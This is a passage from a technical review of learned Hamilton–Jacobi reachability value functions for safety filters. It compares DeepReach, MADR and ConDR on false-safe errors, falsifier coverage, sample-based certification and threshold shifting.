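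Just before the corrected part, the learned front has to fall back to its old, lagging position. If it does so over 0.05 time units, it moves at speed 1 in the wrong direction there, and the residual has a size of 2. The largest residual over all times is therefore the same after each of those 19 rounds, which looks like no progress. The largest residual in each slice of time would show the violation moving steadily away from $T$. On a finite horizon, this movement eventually removes the error, provided that the earlier repairs hold. If the loop has to stop after ten rounds, however, it has corrected half the horizon without improving any decisions at the start of the horizon.

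*A Novel Adaptive Causal Sampling Method for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2022) argues that, for this reason, the residual alone is a poor guide to sampling, and that the choice of sample points should also follow the order in which the equation carries information. Its tests use equations from physics. The repair method of Kresse and colleagues follows a similar order. A car moving too fast to brake in time may be safe at this moment, but no action can keep it safe. When the algorithm finds no safe action for such a state, it moves the repair one step earlier and requires the new action to keep the car safe for one step longer.

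In reachability, the evidence that errors move this way comes mostly from the structure of the equation. Park and Tu report value errors only at the start of the horizon, as do Givens and colleagues, so a repair that stopped halfway would look the same in their results as one that never began.

### Errors that move to the safe side

In example A, with 2 time units left, the learned boundary lies at 2.8 and the true one at 3. Lowering every value by 0.4 moves the learned boundary to 3.2, which reduces the false-safe share from 4% to zero but raises the false-alarm share from zero to 4%. A test for false-safe states alone would find no errors, so an evaluation has to report the volumes of both false-safe and false-alarm states.

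Reachability offers direct evidence for this movement, including the shrinking safe sets of Yang and colleagues. A milder case is hidden in the results of Park and Tu for the 13-dimensional quadrotor. Their averages for precision, overlap and the share of safe rollouts together determine both kinds of disagreement between a network and its own rollouts:

| Training | Predicted safe but failed | Predicted unsafe but stayed safe |
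|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Steered sampling | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| MPC-guided | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Compared with uniform sampling, steering reduced the dangerous kind of disagreement by about six percentage points and increased the other kind by about two. MPC guidance reduced both. The figures are approximate because they come from averages over three runs, and each network is tested on its own controller's rollouts.

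Retraining can also reduce total error while increasing false-safe errors, which are the dangerous kind. In the Air3D experiments of Givens and colleagues, MADR misjudged 0.42% of the state space, compared with 0.56% for DeepReach, and overlapped more with the true tube (0.952 compared with 0.939). But MADR's false-safe volume was about twelve times as large (0.23% compared with 0.019%), and its collision rate under the safety filter was 9.0%, compared with 4.6%. Choosing by overlap alone would have favored the more dangerous network. These networks were trained separately, not in successive rounds of one loop, but the same exchange could go unnoticed in a retraining loop evaluated only by overlap.

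### Errors that the search no longer finds

A falsifier that uses the network's gradient changes whenever the network does. In example A, a rollout with the learned disturbance pushes the point towards the origin and exposes the false-safe strip. Suppose retraining leaves the strip as it is but creates a shallow dip in the learned value at $|x|=1.5$. The learned disturbance pushes the point towards lower learned values, so it now stops the point in the dip, where the margin is 0.5. Every rollout from the strip then passes, although 4% of the interval is still false-safe. A second disturbance that does not depend on the network, such as a constant push towards the origin, would still expose the strip.

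Several results show that one falsifier can miss what another finds. The verifier of Yang and colleagues found 21 counterexamples after their search had stopped finding any, and the grid pursuer of Teoh and colleagues caught an evader that their learned pursuer hardly ever caught. Givens and colleagues tested their filters on Air6D, starting only from truly safe states, against one pursuer that always turns towards the evader and another that follows the gradient of a fixed DeepReach network. Switching to the second pursuer raised the collision rate from 3.4% to 9.8% for DeepReach, from 4.8% to 11.3% for MADR and from 2.1% to 7.8% for ConDR.

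These comparisons prove that errors remain after the first test, but not that retraining introduced them, because nobody ran the second falsifier both before and after retraining.

### How to tell removal from displacement

An evaluation that covers all four movements needs five measurements.

1. After each round, draw new uniform random states that have played no part in training. Run the old and the new network on them, and count the fixed and the broken states separately.
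2. Report the false-safe and the false-alarm volume before and after the round.
3. Divide the horizon into slices and search each one for its largest residual.
4. Attack both networks with a second falsifier that uses neither the network's gradient nor the search that supplied the training points.
5. Train a copy of the old network on uniform samples for as long as the whole round took, including the search and any calls to a verifier.

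The samples have to be large because the errors are rare. DeepReach's false-safe states fill about 0.019% of the state space in Air3D. A sample of 10,000 states would contain about two of them, while a sample of 400,000 would contain about 76, enough to measure their volume to within roughly 11%. Testing both networks on the same states also makes the comparison more precise. If an update fixes 150 states and breaks 100, the net gain is 50 states, with a standard error of about 16.

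The second measurement requires the true values. For systems too large to solve on a grid, rollouts can partly replace them if there is no disturbance. With a disturbance, the evaluation depends more heavily on the residual and the second falsifier.

Unlike the other baselines, the equal-time baseline separates the effect of the counterexamples from the effect of extra training. Extra training usually improves a network wherever the points are, so improvement after a round does not prove that the counterexamples helped. In the run that Solanki and colleagues describe, the failed check and the retraining together took about 203 seconds, so the fair comparison would be another 203 seconds of training on uniform points.

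That run still contains the clearest published case of retraining removing an error, because the solver refuted one bound before retraining and proved a tighter one afterwards. The proof covers the whole domain, so it rules out an equally large error at other states, at earlier times, or anywhere the search could not reach. It also limits the error whether the learned value is too high or too low. Errors smaller than the new bound could still have moved or grown, and the paper does not report the false-safe or false-alarm volume.

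Yang and colleagues come nearest to tracking both kinds of error through a retraining loop. For Robot Arm, they plot the share of safe states kept and the cumulative number of counterexamples during fine-tuning, and the final proof rules out false-safe states for the modelled system. The count includes only the counterexamples that the search and the verifier happened to find, so it does not measure the volume of false-safe states during fine-tuning.

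Park and Tu measure both kinds of disagreement, but only for the final network and without a second falsifier. Their uniform baseline uses the same number of collocation points as the steered method, but not the same computing time. Givens and colleagues use a grid solution and two pursuers, but their method has no rounds to compare. None of these four papers makes all five measurements.

### Why the same samples cannot train and certify

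Testing the retrained network only on states the program has already collected can miss errors elsewhere, although it may save computation. Suppose 5% of all states fail a test, and the program draws 3,000 states at random, of which about 150 fail. If it retrains the network until all 3,000 pass but corrects only small neighbourhoods around the failing states, 4.9% of all states could still fail.

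For 3,000 independent samples without a failure, the usual formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of states fail. The true share here is 49 times as large, so a new draw of 3,000 would contain about 147 failures. The formula is based on the probability that a network with many failing states would pass by luck, and it is valid only if the samples did not influence the network. Here, training on the samples made the pass certain.

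The correction method of Lin and Bansal respects this rule, though it adjusts a threshold and not the network. The guarantee rests only on the last batch, which contains no failures and so leaves the threshold unchanged. To limit the unsafe share to $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, the batch needs

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\beta+1\right)$$

states, drawn independently from those above the threshold.

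Repeated testing also raises the chance of accepting a bad network. If every round's network is bad and each independent test has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance that at least one passes in 20 rounds is 64%. A smaller $\beta$ fixes this but requires more samples. For $\epsilon=0.1\%$, lowering $\beta$ from 5% to $10^{-16}$ raises the batch size from about 8,000 to about 75,700 and makes the total risk over 20 rounds negligible.

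Feng and colleagues likewise use new random rollouts to certify their finished networks.

### Placing errors on the safe side

A safety filter can tolerate errors in the value function as long as the function never overestimates safety. If some error is unavoidable, training might therefore aim for errors that label safe states as unsafe. ConDR (Conservative DeepReach), which Givens and colleagues introduced in November 2026, does this through the form of the network and the loss, without searching for counterexamples.

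The network has the form that Park and Tu use, $V_\theta=l-(T-t)\,\rho(O_\theta)$, with softplus, a smooth function that is always positive, as $\rho$. The learned value is therefore exact at time $T$ and below the margin at every earlier time. What remains is the rate $q_\theta=\partial_t V_\theta+H_\theta$, which must not be negative. ConDR aims for a rate of at least $\epsilon$, so that the network can fall short by up to $\epsilon$ and still satisfy the inequality. In the sign convention used here, the loss is

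$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\epsilon-q_\theta)\big]+0.15\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,q_\theta-\epsilon)\big]+1.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(|q_\theta-\epsilon|,\;l-V_\theta)\big].$$

The first term penalises a rate that is too low, which is the dangerous direction. The second penalises a rate that is too high, but only 15% as strongly. The third guards against calling everything unsafe. A very low value function satisfies the safety inequality easily, but its value is far below the margin and its rate is usually far above $\epsilon$. The third term penalises the smaller of these two gaps, so it is zero only if, at every state and time, at least one of the gaps is zero.

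If the network solved this shifted problem exactly, its value $V_\epsilon$ would satisfy

$$V(x,t)-\epsilon\,(T-t)\;\le\; V_\epsilon(x,t)\;\le\; V(x,t).$$

The exact solution would have no false-safe states and would lose a limited amount of safety margin. In example A with $\epsilon=0.02$, it lies 0.04 below the true value with 2 time units left. The boundary moves from 3 to 3.04, which creates false alarms on 0.8% of the interval. A trained network only approximates this solution, and ConDR still violated the inequality at 1% to 3% of the sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach.

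Givens and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.02$ on three systems and 0.085 on the quadrotor. The table gives collision rates under the safety filter from starting states some distance from the failure set but not verified as safe.

| System | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 26.5% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 4.7% |
| Air6D | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
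| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions on all four systems. Its filter intervened about as often as the other filters, except on the quadrotor, where it took over on 1.4% of the time steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach and 1.2% for MADR. The last two systems have no grid solution, so it is unclear how many of their collisions were avoidable. MADR did poorly on Air3D, but Teoh and colleagues found it much better than DeepReach in the chase between wheeled robots, so the ranking of the baselines depends on the system and the training settings.

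For Air3D, the grid solution shows how much of the gain came from moving errors rather than removing them. The volumes below are shares of the state space, calculated from the published error rates. The collision rates are for starts verified as safe, against the pursuer that always turns towards the evader.

| Method | False-safe | False alarm | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.019% | 0.54% | 4.6% |
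| DeepReach with $V_\theta<l$ built in | 0.012% | 0.32% | 1.9% |
| ConDR | 0.008% | 0.65% | 0.0% |

Building the inequality into the network reduced both kinds of error and more than halved the collisions, so this step removed errors. The new loss and the margin then doubled the false-alarm volume. Their effect on the false-safe volume is uncertain because four of the five ConDR networks had no false-safe states, one was an outlier, and the volumes are small enough for grid error to matter. The remaining collisions disappeared, perhaps because the new loss also improved the gradient that steers the evader.

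The loss depends on the inequality built into the network. Without that inequality, but with the same loss and margin, 9.0% of the trajectories ended in collision, about twice the rate for DeepReach. This is probably because $l-V_\theta$ is negative wherever the learned value exceeds the margin, so the third term rewards the error it should prevent.

The margin also protects against errors in the model. If the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most $\epsilon$, a network whose rate is at least $\epsilon$ everywhere still has no false-safe states. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction without updating the filter's model. Collision rates stayed roughly constant until that fraction reached about $\epsilon$, then rose. But the overlap with the true tube fell roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$.

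### Shifting the threshold instead

The older way to make errors fall on the safe side does not retrain the network. Lin and Bansal raise the filter's threshold to the highest learned value at any state from which a rollout failed. Because the weights stay the same, this cannot create new false-safe states. It only corrects existing ones and turns some safe states into false alarms.

How many false alarms the threshold adds depends on whether the errors are alike. In example A, the highest learned value at an unsafe state is 0.2 with 2 time units left, and a threshold of 0.2 puts the boundary exactly at 3 on both sides. If the network were wrong only on the right, the same threshold would repair that side but add a false-alarm strip 0.2 wide on the left. Retraining could in principle repair one side without affecting the other.

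For a well-trained network that steers a car around a circle, Lin and Bansal found a threshold of −0.0016. The network was slightly too cautious, so the correction enlarged the safe set a little. When the task was to reach the circle, the correction removed 10% of the learned safe set, and for three cars with nine state variables it removed 26%. About five of a million new states from the three cars' corrected set led to a collision. Lin and Bansal suggest using such failures to refine the network in a targeted way, but they left this to future work.

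Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with shifted versions of DeepReach and MADR. On Air3D, the baselines needed a threshold of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions from verified-safe starts, and their filters then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR's did without a shift. This is good evidence that ConDR does more than lower every value by the same amount, at least on Air3D.

Their comparison of volumes is weaker. They set each network's threshold so that the network missed at most 5%, 3% or 1% of the unsafe states, then measured the learned unsafe region. At 1%, ConDR's region was slightly smaller than DeepReach's on Air3D (8.82% of the state space against 9.00%) and about the same size on Air6D (7.63% against 7.60%). But on Air3D both networks missed far less than 1% before their thresholds were shifted, so matching them at 1% made both less safe. The test does not show which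 network has the smaller unsafe region at ConDR's original miss rate.

Threshold shifting can also help to judge a refinement loop. For a system without a disturbance, one can correct the threshold with new random rollouts before and after each round and compare the remaining safe volumes. A false-safe state with a high learned value raises the threshold wherever it lies, and false alarms reduce the volume directly. Moving errors to other states or turning false-safe errors into false alarms therefore does not by itself increase the volume. Feng and colleagues report this kind of volume for their finished networks, but not after each round of training.
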